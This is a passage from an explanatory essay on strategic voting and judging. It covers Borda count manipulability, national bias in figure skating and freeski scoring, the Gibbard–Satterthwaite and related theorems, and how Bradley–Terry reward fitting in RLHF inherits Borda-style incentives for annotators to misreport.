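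The aggregation rule still affects how much collusion can achieve. If all six juries gave one another their top five places, each country would receive an average total of 43 points from its five allies. A median of the 20 juries' scores would change less, because five inflated scores could move it up only a few places among the honest scores. But collusion is easier to detect than burying by one jury. The EBU could compare six similar lists with those of the 15 other juries, whereas a single odd ranking might reflect unusual taste.

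### Comparing Borda with other rules

In none of these cases did the same people vote under another rule in a matching contest. A theoretical comparison can hold the voters fixed. Teplova and Ianovski call rule A more manipulable than rule B if, in every electorate where a voter can gain by lying under B, a voter can also gain by lying under A. This test requires no assumption about which preferences are common.

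Even with seven voters and three candidates, a single voter can manipulate some elections under the Borda count but not under plurality voting, and others under plurality but not Borda. Suppose ties go to the candidate whose letter comes first, and four voters rank A, B, C, two rank B, A, C and one ranks B, C, A. Under plurality, A wins by 4 to 3, and no single voter can gain by lying. Under Borda, A and B tie on 10 points, so A wins, but either of the voters with the ranking B, A, C can elect B by ranking A last. Now suppose three voters rank A, B, C, three rank B, C, A and one ranks C, B, A. Under plurality, A wins a tie with B, but C's supporter can elect B by voting for B. Under Borda, B wins with 10 points to A's 6 and C's 5, and no single voter can gain by lying.

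Teplova and Ianovski prove that such disagreements are the norm. They study rules that give points only to a voter's top $k$ candidates, either one point each or $k$, $k-1$ and so on down to 1. The descending version includes plurality, Kiribati's rule and the full Borda count. Within each family, the test ranks no rule above another, except that with only two voters, a descending rule with a longer list is more manipulable than one with a shorter list, unless the longer one is the full Borda count.

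Researchers who want an overall comparison therefore have to assume how preferences are distributed and count how often manipulation is possible. *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules* (Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy, 2020) did this for coalitions in large electorates with four or five candidates, assuming that every division of the voters among the possible rankings is equally likely. It compared plurality, Borda and antiplurality, which gives a point to every candidate except the one a voter ranks last. Antiplurality was by far the least manipulable. Under that rule, each coalition member can withhold a point from only one candidate, so the coalition has to divide its last places among all the rivals it wants its candidate to overtake.

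Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, simulated elections under eight rules, using three models of voters' preferences. He estimated how often honest voting was stable, meaning that no group of voters could all gain by changing their ballots. These estimates measure opportunities to manipulate, and real voters may miss them or fail to coordinate. The Borda count, approval voting and adding up numeric scores were among the most vulnerable rules, while instant runoff, which uses the same ranked ballots as the Borda count, was the least vulnerable. The Borda count was also the most vulnerable to candidates who enter a race to change its result.

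## Figure skating's change from rankings to numeric scores

Figure skating judges in effect submitted rankings until 2004, and have submitted numeric ratings since then. The International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport, made the change after a scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics. Researchers can therefore compare how much judges favoured their compatriots under the two formats.

### Marks that only ranked the skaters

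Under the old system, known as 6.0, each judge gave a skater two marks between 0 and 6, one for technical merit and one for presentation. The ISU used these marks only to determine each judge's ranking of the skaters. A panel had an odd number of judges, up to nine, and the majority decided. If five of nine judges ranked A first and B second, and the other four did the reverse, A won.

The size of a judge's preference had no effect. If a judge gave A 5.8 and 5.9 and gave B 5.8 and 5.8, A's lead of a tenth of a point counted as much as a lead of two points would have. A dishonest judge therefore had nothing to gain from exaggeration, but a small change in his marks could be enough to change the result. If the panel favored A five to four, this judge could make B the winner by taking two tenths off A's marks, and the new marks would still have been plausible.

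The ISU later listed weaknesses of the system. Judges tended to mark early skaters down to leave room for later ones, and they never had to explain their marks, which the ISU thought encouraged dishonesty.

At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, the Russian pair Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze beat the Canadians Jamie Salé and David Pelletier by five judges to four. The Canadians had skated flawlessly, according to EBSCO's *French Judge Admits Favoring Russian Figure Skaters in Winter Olympics*. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said that her federation had pressured her to favour the Russians, but later took this back. The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* reports that the International Olympic Committee gave the Canadians a second gold medal, and that the International Skating Union voted to change the judging system four months after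 the affair.

*National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviews 68 studies and notes that analyses of the marks found no direct evidence of misconduct by Le Gougne. Her marks could hardly have provided much evidence, since four other judges had also put the Russians first.

Majority vote between two options is strategyproof when voters are asked whom they want to win. That did not protect this contest, because the ISU asked its judges who had skated better. A judge who thinks the Canadians skated better but wants the Russians to win can help the Russians only by misreporting her judgment, and this is true under any sensible rule that gives her vote any weight.

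### Scores for every element

The system that replaced 6.0 in 2004 assigns a base value to every jump, spin and lift. Judges grade how well the skater performed each one and also mark broader qualities, such as composition, on a ten-point scale. The skater's score is the sum of these.

When the ISU first combined the marks, a computer picked nine of the twelve judges who scored each programme at random, according to Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance*. It then dropped the highest and lowest marks in each category and averaged the rest. The judges were anonymous, so the public could not tell who had given which mark.

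Random selection and anonymity make vote trading harder. If a judge had promised to help a foreign skater, there was a one in four chance that her marks would not count, and the judge she had traded with could not tell from the published marks whether she had kept her promise. But there are 220 ways to pick nine judges from twelve, and in a close contest the winner could depend on which nine the computer picked. Braeunig points out that leaving out judges at random helps some athletes and hurts others, because some judges are stricter than others.

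### How an inflated mark survives trimming

The ISU's new rule was a trimmed mean. Suppose nine judges honestly mark a skater's composition at 7.5, 7.75, 8, 8, 8.25, 8.25, 8.5, 8.75 and 9. One of the two judges who gave 8.25 now decides to help the skater.

| This judge's mark | Plain mean of nine | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 8.25 (honest) | 8.22 | 8.21 |
| 8.75 | 8.28 | 8.29 |
| 9 | 8.31 | 8.32 |
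| 10 | 8.42 | 8.32 |

A mark of 10 raises the plain mean by 1.75/9, or 0.19 points. The trimmed mean excludes the 10 but still rises by 0.11, because it now includes the 9 it previously excluded. A mark of 9 would raise the trimmed mean by the same amount, and it wouldn't look suspicious because another judge honestly gave a 9.

Trimming doesn't protect against smaller lies. A mark of 8.75 moves the trimmed mean slightly more than the plain mean, because the trimmed mean averages seven marks instead of nine. A judge can also add a little to every element's mark while staying within the range of the other marks.

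One judge can move a trimmed mean of nine marks by at most a seventh of the gap between the highest and lowest marks of the other eight. As with a median, a judge therefore has more power when the others disagree more. In this example, the limit is 1.5/7, or 0.21 points. With a plain mean, the limit would be 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

If the two judges who gave 8.25 cooperate and both report 10, trimming removes only one of the 10s, and the trimmed mean rises by 0.36 points. That is more than three times what one of them could achieve alone, whereas under a plain mean two judges achieve twice as much as one. Trimming can therefore give judges more reason to find a partner. Braeunig says excessive trimming may have encouraged vote trading in skating, but that the causal link is unclear.

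### Before and after the reform

Anonymous marking made the reform hard to evaluate. When the ISU published each judge's marks by name, researchers could compare a judge's mark for a compatriot with the other judges' marks for the same performance. After the reform, the public knew who was on the panel but not which judge had given which mark.

In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Zitzewitz (2014) therefore estimated how much a skater benefits from having a compatriot on the panel. This "compatriot-judge effect" includes both the compatriot's own favouritism and any help other judges give in return for votes elsewhere. He could not separate the two because the marks were anonymous.

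Zitzewitz concluded that the effect increased slightly after the reform. Braeunig's review instead reports a decrease, from 17.8% of a standard deviation under the 6.0 system to 13.7% under the new one. This standard deviation measures how much judges' marks for the same performance usually differ. It can change when the marking scale changes, so the percentages don't reliably show whether favouritism rose or fell. By either account, most of the effect remained after the reform.

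Zitzewitz's explanation is that published marks help outsiders catch biased judges but also let judges who trade votes check up on one another. The ISU hid the marks to disrupt collusion, which also prevented most outside monitoring.

The ISU changed the format, the aggregation rule and judges' anonymity at the same time, so comparing judging before and after the reform cannot isolate the effect of the format. Numeric scores may have given judges new opportunities to exaggerate, or they may have reduced bias while anonymity cancelled out the benefit, and the comparison is consistent with both explanations.

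### After anonymity ended

The ISU went back to naming judges before the 2016–17 season but kept numeric scores. This should have reduced bias if anonymity had been the main problem. Braeunig reports that Fang and Ho (2024) found no such reduction in figure skating, although they did not adjust for judges who are lenient towards everyone. In ski jumping, however, publishing judges' scores seems to have reduced national bias.

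BuzzFeed News analysed 17 major skating competitions from October 2016 to December 2017 and found that judges gave skaters from their own country an extra 3.4 points. At the 2018 Olympics, judges gave them an extra 3.9. The ISU later suspended two Chinese judges for national bias at those Games, one for two years and the other for one year. Dumoulin and Mercier, in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*, found bias throughout the sport and concluded that the two suspended judges were not the worst offenders.

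The pattern continued at the 2026 Winter Olympics. Lev Akabas of the sports business publication Sportico found that 30 of 36 judges favoured their compatriots in the short programmes. On average, judges scored their compatriots 1.93 points higher than other judges did in the short programmes and 3.34 points higher in the long programmes. One judge's extra 3.34 points would add 0.37 to a plain mean of nine scores, or 0.48 to a trimmed mean if none of her marks were trimmed, which would matter only in a close contest.

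Newser's *Figure Skating Has a Judging Controversy* reports that the French couple won the ice dance final by 1.43 points overall, ahead of the Americans. The French judge's free dance scores put the French 7.71 points ahead, by far the largest gap on the panel. Even if all her marks had survived the trimming, that gap would have added only 7.71/7, or 1.1 points, to the French lead. On the same assumption, the French would still have won if she had scored the couples level, but would have lost if she had put the Americans more than about 2.3 points ahead. The ISU defended the judging and said that a range of scores on a panel is normal, according to BroBible's *Data Shows Clear Bias In Figure Skating Scoring At Winter Olympics*.

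National bias is not always strategic. A judge may sincerely prefer the style of skating taught in her own country, and BuzzFeed News cautions that judges may not even notice that they favour compatriots. Some studies in Braeunig's review find more bias towards athletes competing for medals, which suggests calculation, but other studies do not. Changing the format or aggregation rule would not correct a sincere preference for a national style, though trimming could limit its effect.

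National federations choose skating judges, so a judge may improve her chances of reappointment by favouring her country's skaters. In ski jumping, the international federation appoints the judges, and Braeunig reports less bias there than in skating.

### A sport that changed only the averaging

Freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a long channel of snow, comes closer to a controlled test of trimming. Judges have always given each run a single score out of 100 and been named in the published results. Until the 2018/19 season, each run's final score was the mean of five judges' scores. The sport then switched to panels of six or occasionally seven and began dropping the highest and lowest scores.

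Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied 29,383 scores from before and after trimming began. For each run, they compared the score from a skier's compatriot with the scores from the other judges, adjusting for how lenient each judge was that season. Before trimming, judges gave compatriots an extra 0.365 points on average. Afterwards, they gave an extra 0.125 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

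That apparent fall of two thirds is not statistically significant either. The evidence is clearest in the men's finals, where the bias fell significantly, from 0.635 to 0.105 points. In the women's finals it hardly changed, from 0.477 to 0.468. Before trimming, compatriot judges in men's events gave the highest score on the panel 28.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Afterwards they did so 19.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance.

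A larger panel could explain only part of this. If the sixth judge always gave the same score as a biased compatriot, the measured bias would fall by a fifth without anyone changing their behaviour. From the 2019/20 season, the sport used an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores, which may also have discouraged extreme scores. But Krumer and colleagues note that judges' scores for the same run did not become more alike after the alert was introduced.

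Trimming still leaves a biased judge with a reason to inflate her score, because even a score that gets dropped can raise the average. Krumer and colleagues suggest that concern for reputation discourages this. The results sheet crosses out the dropped scores, so anyone can see which judge gave them. If reputation is why bias fell, trimming may work best when judges are named, and skating lost much of the benefit by combining trimming with anonymity.

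Numeric scores and named judges do not guarantee impartiality in ski jumping either. *Nationalistic bias among international experts* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found significant favouritism towards compatriots, and more of it among judges from more corrupt countries.

No study of these sports changes only the format. The nearest comparison in skating is between named judges under 6.0 and named judges since 2016. But the aggregation rule also differs between those periods, and a tenth-of-a-point change that reversed the order of two skaters under 6.0 has no equivalent in the new scores. The skating evidence shows that national bias can persist under numeric scores, with or without anonymity, but not whether rankings would have produced more or less bias.

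## What the theorems on numeric and rank-order ballots prove

Means, trimmed means and Borda counts can all give a rater a reason to lie. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, when raters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, every non-random rule for choosing one winner from the rankings has this problem unless a single rater always decides the result.

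### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem applies to rules that always pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three items can win under such a rule, and raters may prefer the items in any order, then the rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship. In a dictatorship, the same rater's favourite among the items that can win always wins, whatever the other raters report.

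Satterthwaite's 1975 version of the theorem covers rankings, but Durand (2015) points out in *Towards less manipulable voting systems* that Gibbard's 1973 version covers ballots of any kind. Gibbard's version therefore also applies to ratings and sets of pairwise comparisons, and a designer can't avoid it by changing the ballot format.

With only three raters and three responses, a rater can gain by misreporting his ranking. Suppose the honest rankings are A, B, C for one rater, B, C, A for another and C, A, B for the last, and that any response with two first places must win. Each response has only one first place, so the rule has to pick a winner some other way. Say it picks A, the last choice of the rater who ranks them B, C, A. If he reports C, B, A instead, C has two first places and wins, and he prefers C to A.

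Picking B or C would not help, because the three rankings form a cycle. Whichever response wins, the rater who likes it least can elect his second choice by ranking that choice first. So every rule that respects a majority of first places can be manipulated on these ballots. The full theorem does not require the assumption about majorities.

The theorem also requires that at least three responses can win and that raters can hold any preference ordering. Both conditions are necessary. A majority vote between A and B that ignores C is strategyproof, but only two responses can win. The median is strategyproof for raters with single-peaked preferences, but that restriction rules out some orderings.

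The theorem proves only that, for some set of ballots, some rater can gain by lying. This is true of plurality voting, instant runoff and the Borda count. But *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* shows that under all three, no profitable lie improves the best or the worst result a voter could get.

### Why a choice between two options escapes

When A and B are the only options, majority vote is strategyproof. Rater 5 prefers B, and voting honestly for B is also the most rater 5 can do to help B win.

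Grossi presents Kenneth May's 1952 theorem about votes between two options with an odd number of voters. It shows that majority vote is the only rule that always names one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never makes an option lose because it gained a vote.

This protection disappears if strong preferences count for more. Suppose raters can mark a preference as slight or strong, a strong one counts three times as much, and honest raters mark a preference as strong when the gap is three points or more. In the running example, only rater 3 has a strong preference, so A beats B by 5 to 2. If raters 4 and 5 both claim strong preferences for B, B wins by 6 to 5. If everyone exaggerates, the majority's favourite wins again, as it did when ratings were averaged.

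Pairwise comparisons protect against strategic rating only when there are two possible results. A developer who asks raters to compare A with B, A with C, and B with C, and then combines the answers, is choosing among three responses, so Gibbard's theorem applies.

### Letting chance decide

Elections rarely use lotteries, but a chatbot routinely does when it samples its answers. Lotteries also allow strategyproof rules that are not dictatorships. One is random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and follows that rater's first choice, so no rater can gain by lying. In the running example, A has a 60% chance of winning and B has a 40% chance.

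Another rule draws two responses at random and holds a majority vote between them. With the raters' honest rankings, A wins two thirds of the time and B wins one third. But even if all five raters put A first, the rule compares B with C a third of the time, and then A can't win.

Gibbard showed in 1977 that there are few possibilities beyond these two examples. As Carroll (2018) summarises the result in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*, every strategyproof rule that turns rankings into a lottery is a random mixture of dictatorships and rules under which only two options can win. If the rule must also treat raters alike and always elect an option that everyone puts first, the only possibility is random dictatorship in which each rater is equally likely to be the dictator.

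Random dictatorship is a poor way to find a compromise. If five raters have five different favourites, and each scores a sixth response just below their own favourite, the sixth response never wins.

Numeric ballots can show how much everyone likes the compromise, but Gibbard's conclusion still holds for them. In a 1980 working paper, Aanund Hylland considered raters who report utilities, numbers that measure how much they value each option, and who judge a lottery by its expected utility (the sum of each option's utility times its chance). He found that with three or more options, a strategyproof rule that always elects a unanimous favourite has to be a random dictatorship, so it can use only the raters' first choices.

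### Two reports with the same order

Hylland's conclusion depends on the rule electing a unanimous favourite. Without that requirement, a strategyproof rule can respond to how strongly raters prefer one option to another. Suppose a rule draws a rater at random and lets him choose between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. One rater values A, B and C at 100, 90 and 0, and another values them at 100, 10 and 0. They have the same ranking, but the coin flip is worth 50 to both, so the first chooses B and the second chooses the coin flip. Neither has a reason to lie, since whoever is drawn gets the choice he prefers.

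*Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) studies rules under which small changes in a rater's numbers cause only small changes in the lottery. It proves that a strategyproof rule meeting a strict version of this condition can use only the order of each rater's preferences. Unlike Hylland's theorem, this result does not assume that a unanimous favourite wins.

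The argument is simplest with two options, A and B. With the other raters' reports fixed, let $p$ be A's chance of winning if a rater reports that A is better than B by $g$ points, and $p'$ its chance if he reports a gap of $g'$. For honest reporting to be optimal, we need $g\,p \ge g\,p'$ when his true gap is $g$, and $g'p' \ge g'p$ when it is $g'$. Both gaps are positive, so $p$ and $p'$ must be equal. Otherwise, a rater who prefers A, however mildly, would submit whichever number gave A the higher chance of winning.

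With three options, write $v$ for a rater's utilities and $f(v)$ for the chances that the options get when he reports $v$. His expected utility from honesty is

$$U(v) = v \cdot f(v) \ \ge\ v \cdot f(v') \quad \text{for every other report } v'$$

Two raters whose utilities differ only in scale, such as 100, 90 and 0 for one and 10, 9 and 0 for the other, would make the same choice between any two lotteries. Since neither can gain by copying the other's report, each must find the lotteries produced by their two reports equally good.

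They could still be different lotteries, which Ehlers and colleagues rule out using the shape of $U$. Because honesty is optimal, $U(v)$ is the largest of the values $v \cdot f(v')$ over all possible reports $v'$. Each of these is a linear function of $v$, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. A convex function may have kinks, but it has a single slope almost everywhere, and wherever $U$ does, that slope is $f(v)$. Multiplying all the utilities by ten multiplies $U$ by ten but leaves its slope, and therefore the lottery, unchanged. The lottery could change only at the kinks, and ordinary continuity prevents that.

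This rules out a natural way for a chatbot to choose among responses, which is to pick each response with probability proportional to its total score. A rater who doubled all his ratings would change those probabilities, which can't happen under a continuous strategyproof rule.

The two reports (100, 90, 0) and (100, 10, 0) differ only in intensity. Dividing both by 1,000 gives (0.1, 0.09, 0) and (0.1, 0.01, 0). Only the scale has changed, so each report still leads to the same lottery as before, but the reports are now only 0.08 apart. Dividing by larger numbers brings them as close together as one likes. If reports that are close enough must always lead to nearly the same lottery, the two lotteries must be identical, because dividing never changes them. Repeating the argument for one rater after another shows that the rule ignores everyone's intensities.

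### What continuity excludes

Ordinary continuity excludes the choice between B and a coin flip, because the lottery changes abruptly when B's value passes 50. The last step of the proof needs uniform continuity, which applies the same standard of closeness to all reports with the same order, including those near zero. Uniform continuity also excludes some rules that look smooth. Ehlers and colleagues give an example for a rater who ranks A first, B second and C third. If $\theta$ is B's value on a scale where A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, A's chance is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\theta^2}{4}$, B's is $\tfrac{\theta}{2}$ and C gets the rest.

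| Report | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 0 | 29.75% | 45% | 25.25% |
| 100, 10, 0 | 49.75% | 5% | 45.25% |

A rater who truly values B at 90 expects 70.25 points of utility from honesty and 54.25 from the other report. In general, on the scale from 0 to 1, reporting $\theta'$ instead of $\theta$ lowers his expected utility by $(\theta-\theta')^2/4$, so honesty is strictly best. The rule uses intensity, but it fails uniform continuity because a rater who hardly cares about the result could move B's chance from 45% to 5% by changing one number from 0.09 to 0.01.

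That is a debatable reason to reject a rule. Carroll calls uniform continuity a strong requirement, and notes that if it also applied between reports with different orders, a rater's report could not affect the result at all. The proof also works only if raters can report utilities arbitrarily close to zero. On a form where everyone must give 100 to his favourite and 0 to his least favourite, nobody can scale his ratings down, and the rule in the table is uniformly continuous. The rule's more serious fault is that it selects the rater's least favourite response at least a quarter of the time.

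Ordinal rules can still be easy to manipulate. The Borda count ignores intensity completely, yet members of Kiribati's parliament exploited it through their pact. Under the conditions of the theorem, ignoring intensity is necessary for a strategyproof rule but far from sufficient. A designer who wants a rule that ignores intensity can still collect numeric ratings and use only their order, as figure skating did under the 6.0 system.

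### Fewer ways to lie

A theorem in *Ordinality of a voting system and reduction of coalitional manipulability* (2014), by François Durand, Fabien Mathieu and Ludovic Noirie, comes closer to a practical case for ordinal rules. It concerns a rule's manipulability rate, the probability that some group of voters could all gain by misreporting together when voters' preferences are drawn at random from a given distribution. The theorem is that if voters' preferences are independent of one another, then for any rule that uses more than orderings there is an ordinal rule whose manipulability rate is no higher.

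The proof in Durand's thesis replaces the voters' numbers with standard scores based only on their rankings. Suppose a developer picks the response with the highest mean rating. If he instead reads only the order from each form and fills in scores such as 7, 4 and 1, the rule becomes a Borda count. Filling in 7, 1 and 1 turns it into plurality voting. Durand calls these ordinal versions slices of the original rule.

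If the voters' true scores match the standard ones, the original rule and the slice pick the same honest winner. But voters who lie have fewer options under the slice, because they can change only the order and not the numbers. Any group that can manipulate the slice can therefore manipulate the original rule too. Now suppose the orders and the standard scores are drawn separately at random, from distributions that together reproduce the original distribution of preferences. The original rule's manipulability rate is then at least the average rate of the slices, so at least one slice has a rate no higher than the original's.

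In the running example, raters 4 and 5 can elect B under the mean and force a tie under the Borda count, but they can't help B under plurality voting.

The slice that the theorem guarantees may be no harder to manipulate than the original rule, and which slice it is depends on the distribution of preferences. It may assign different standard scores to different voters, so it need not treat them equally. Durand also says that the theorem alone does not exclude a dictatorship, which would trivially prevent manipulation. The independence assumption can be weakened but not dropped, and it is doubtful for raters who have all read the same guidelines or belong to the same political party. The Borda count, an ordinal rule, was particularly manipulable in both Durand's and Green-Armytage's simulations, so replacing ratings with an arbitrary ordinal rule does not guarantee less manipulation.

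### Honesty on average

In *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, Kim (2013) replaces strategyproofness with a weaker requirement, that honesty be a rater's best strategy on average, given what the rater believes about the others and assuming that they are honest. Kim also assumes that raters' preferences are independent and that no option is expected to be more popular than another.

Under those assumptions, even the Borda count makes honesty optimal, because a rater who doesn't know which response is the main rival to his favourite doesn't know which one to rank dishonestly low. More generally, if no other ordinal rule would make every rater better off than a given ordinal rule does, then some ordinal rule that makes honesty optimal gives every rater the same expected utility as the given rule.

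Kim then shows that a cardinal rule can do better. In his example, two people choose among three options. Each values his favourite at 1 and his least favourite at 0, and the value of the middle option is equally likely to be anything in between. Each person submits a ranking and reports whether the middle option is worth at least 0.71 to him. The rule gives his favourite 1 point and his least favourite 0. The middle option gets 0.85 points if he says it is worth at least 0.71, and 0.35 otherwise, which are the average values above and below that cutoff. The option with the most points wins.

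Reporting a high value for the middle option makes it more likely to win and the favourite less likely to. For someone who values the middle option at $1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.71), the gains and losses cancel out, so people on either side of that threshold prefer to tell the truth. The two people's combined expected utility is 1.625, less than 3% above the 1.583 they get under the Borda count, the best ordinal rule in this setting. Kim proves that a rule of this kind beats every ordinal rule whenever there are at least three options and at least five people with the same distribution of utilities.

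Ehlers and colleagues also extend their theorem to honesty on average. This is compatible with Kim's result because Kim's rule isn't continuous: the chances a person expects jump as the value of his middle option passes the threshold. Ehlers and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions about raters' beliefs, electing the option with the highest total of reported utilities fails even the weaker standard of honesty on average.

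The result depends heavily on the assumption that no option is more popular beforehand. In a variant of Kim's example where two of the options are popular, the Borda count again gives some people a reason to lie. To set the threshold, the designer also has to know how utilities are distributed.

### When asking for an order is enough

Carroll shows that a designer whose goals depend only on how people rank the options can still need to know more than the rankings. Suppose there is one rater and four responses. If he ranks them A, D, B, C, the designer wants a coin flip between A and D. If he ranks them B, C, A, D, she wants a coin flip between B and C. If he ranks them A, B, C, D, she would accept either coin flip.

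If she asks only for a ranking, she has to choose one coin flip for everyone who reports A, B, C, D. Suppose she chooses a flip between A and D. A rater who values the four responses at 10, 9, 8 and 0 expects 5 points from that flip and 8.5 from a flip between B and C, so he claims to rank them B, C, A, D. If she chooses the flip between B and C instead, a rater with values of 10, 2, 1 and 0 has a reason to lie. She can avoid the problem by asking the rater which flip he prefers, but his answer depends on how strongly he prefers some responses to others.

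Carroll's main theorem gives conditions under which asking for rankings is enough. There must be at least two raters, none of whom is indifferent between any two options. The designer's goals must depend only on rankings, and the set of lotteries she would accept must meet a technical condition. She must also want honesty to remain optimal even if raters are unsure of their own intensities and could learn about them from other raters' information. In the mortgage example, a rater may be sure that A is better than B but not by how much, and another rater may have noticed a mistake in B that would help him judge the difference. If the designer can meet her goals however the raters' intensities depend on one another's information, she can also meet them by asking only for rankings. This holds even if only very slight dependence is possible.

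The theorem doesn't cover a designer who wants to maximize the raters' total benefit. Her goal depends on how strongly the raters prefer one option to another, and Carroll says she should ask them about this.

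## Pairwise comparisons pooled into one Bradley–Terry reward

In the standard form of RLHF, the developer pools every rater's comparisons and fits a single Bradley–Terry reward to them. Gibbard's theorem implies that if the developer then picks one response out of three or more, some rater can sometimes gain by lying. With pooled comparisons, the lie is often about a response that has no chance of winning, although the theorem itself doesn't show which lies work.

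### Why the fitted order is the order of wins

The best-fitting scores minimise $L$, the sum of $\log(1+e^{-(r_{\text{winner}}-r_{\text{loser}})})$ over all comparisons. Write $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the fitted chance that a response wins when its score is $t$ higher than its rival's. Raising A's score a little lowers this sum for each comparison that A won and increases it for each one that A lost. If $W_A$ is the number of comparisons A won and $n_{Aj}$ is the number of times raters compared A with response $j$, the slope is

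$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_A} = \sum_{j} n_{Aj}\,\sigma(r_A - r_j) \; - \; W_A$$

The first term is A's predicted number of wins under the fitted chances. At the best fit the slope is zero, so every response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. In the running example, A's fitted chance of winning is 66.9% against B and 93.1% against C. With five comparisons of each pair, A's predicted wins are 5 × (0.669 + 0.931) = 8, which matches its actual total.

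Now let raters compare every pair equally often, $n$ times each. Dividing by $n$ gives $W_A/n = \sum_{j \neq A}\sigma(r_A - r_j)$. Adding $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$, as if A had also tied with itself, turns the right-hand side into $f(r_A)$, where

$$f(t) = \sum_{\text{all } j} \sigma(t - r_j)$$

The function $f$ is the same for every response and always increases with $t$, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

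Halpern and colleagues trace the condition on wins to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published the model in a 1928 study of chess, 24 years before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Sports statisticians know that the model reproduces the won-lost order when every team plays every other equally often, as *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, add that the win totals are a sufficient statistic, so once the number of times each pair meets is fixed, the scores depend only on those totals.

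A rater who compares every pair according to a ranking gives each response one win for every response ranked below it. These wins are its Borda points, so the honest win totals of 8, 6 and 1 match the honest Borda totals. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general version for RLHF, where no rater needs to see every pair. They define a response's Borda count as its average chance of being preferred to the other responses, and show that the fitted scores always rank responses by Borda count.

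The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward that can give every response its own score. A real reward model shares its parameters across responses, so it can only approximate the last assumption. The scores must also be finite. According to Hamilton and colleagues, they are finite exactly when, however one splits the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. The running example meets this condition only because rater 3 prefers C to B. Without that label, C would have no wins, and the best fit would push its score down without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues allow a small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite and does not change the theorem.

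Another test of the result used artificial data, with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number. An option above 0.8 was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal chances, depending on a hidden variable such as who the rater was. The option at 0.9 is therefore worth more on average than the one at 0.7, but it wins only about half of its comparisons with a random rival, while the option at 0.7 wins about 80%. The fitted scores followed the Borda count rather than the average value.

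### A false answer about a third response

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences, because voters under the Borda count are known to have that incentive. In the running example, rater 5 prefers B to A and A to C. If he falsely reports that he prefers C to A and answers the other two questions honestly, A's lead over B falls by more than half.

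| Labels | Wins for A, B, C | A's lead over B | Fitted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 8, 6, 1 | 0.70 | 67% |
| Rater 5 reports C over A | 7, 6, 2 | 0.31 | 58% |
| Raters 4 and 5 report C over A | 6, 6, 3 | 0 | 50% |

In all three rows, three labels favor A over B and two favor B over A. Those five labels alone would put A ahead by log(3/2), or 0.41. Honest answers about C raise the lead to 0.70, and rater 5's single false answer lowers it to 0.31.

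This is burying done through pairwise comparisons. Rater 5's three answers match the ranking B, C, A, so a developer checking for raters who contradict themselves would find nothing wrong. Refusing to compare A with C would be much weaker, lowering A's lead only to 0.67. The other labels already imply that A should nearly always beat C, so one more label favoring A has little effect on the fit, while one favoring C has a large effect.

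The Bradley–Terry reward ranks the responses in Borda order, so raters can manipulate it in the same ways as the Borda count. With the weak responses D and E in the pool, rater 5 could elect B under the Borda count by submitting one false ranking, and can do so here by submitting the pairwise labels that match that ranking.

A third option can decide how two others are ordered, even when every rater is honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three options. The first is worth 10 to 60% of raters and nothing to the rest. The second is worth 3 to 90% of raters, including all who like the first, and 1 to the others. The third is worth 2 to everyone. Their average values are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority of raters agrees with that order on every pair. Yet Bradley–Terry gives the second option the highest score, because it wins an average of 65% of its comparisons (40% against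 the first and 90% against the third), while the first wins 60% against each of the others.

Supporters of the first option could correct this by lying. If they were just over a tenth of all raters and claimed to prefer the third option to the second, the first would win. The result would be better on average and closer to what the majority wants, so a lie that benefits the liars doesn't always harm the group.

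### Which pairs the raters see

The equivalence depends on how the developer chooses the pairs. Halpern and colleagues state it for a developer who draws both responses independently from the same source. The fitted reward then ranks responses by their chance of beating a random draw from that source. The source is usually a language model, which tends to produce many versions of the same answer. Two near copies of B were enough to make B win the Borda count, and in RLHF such copies appear without anyone adding them deliberately.

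If raters never see some pairs, the order of the responses' wins no longer determines the order of their rewards. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) considers three types of rater, who rank three responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If the types are equally common and every pair is compared equally often, the responses tie. If nobody compares A with C, the labels favour A over B by two to one and B over C by two to one, so the fit puts A first and C last, although two thirds of the raters prefer C to A. Leaving out a different pair puts B or C first.

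Whoever picks the pairs can therefore change the winner without giving any false labels. Paid annotators seldom have this control, but users who choose when to give feedback have some of it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists choosing which comparisons to provide as a way to shape the result.

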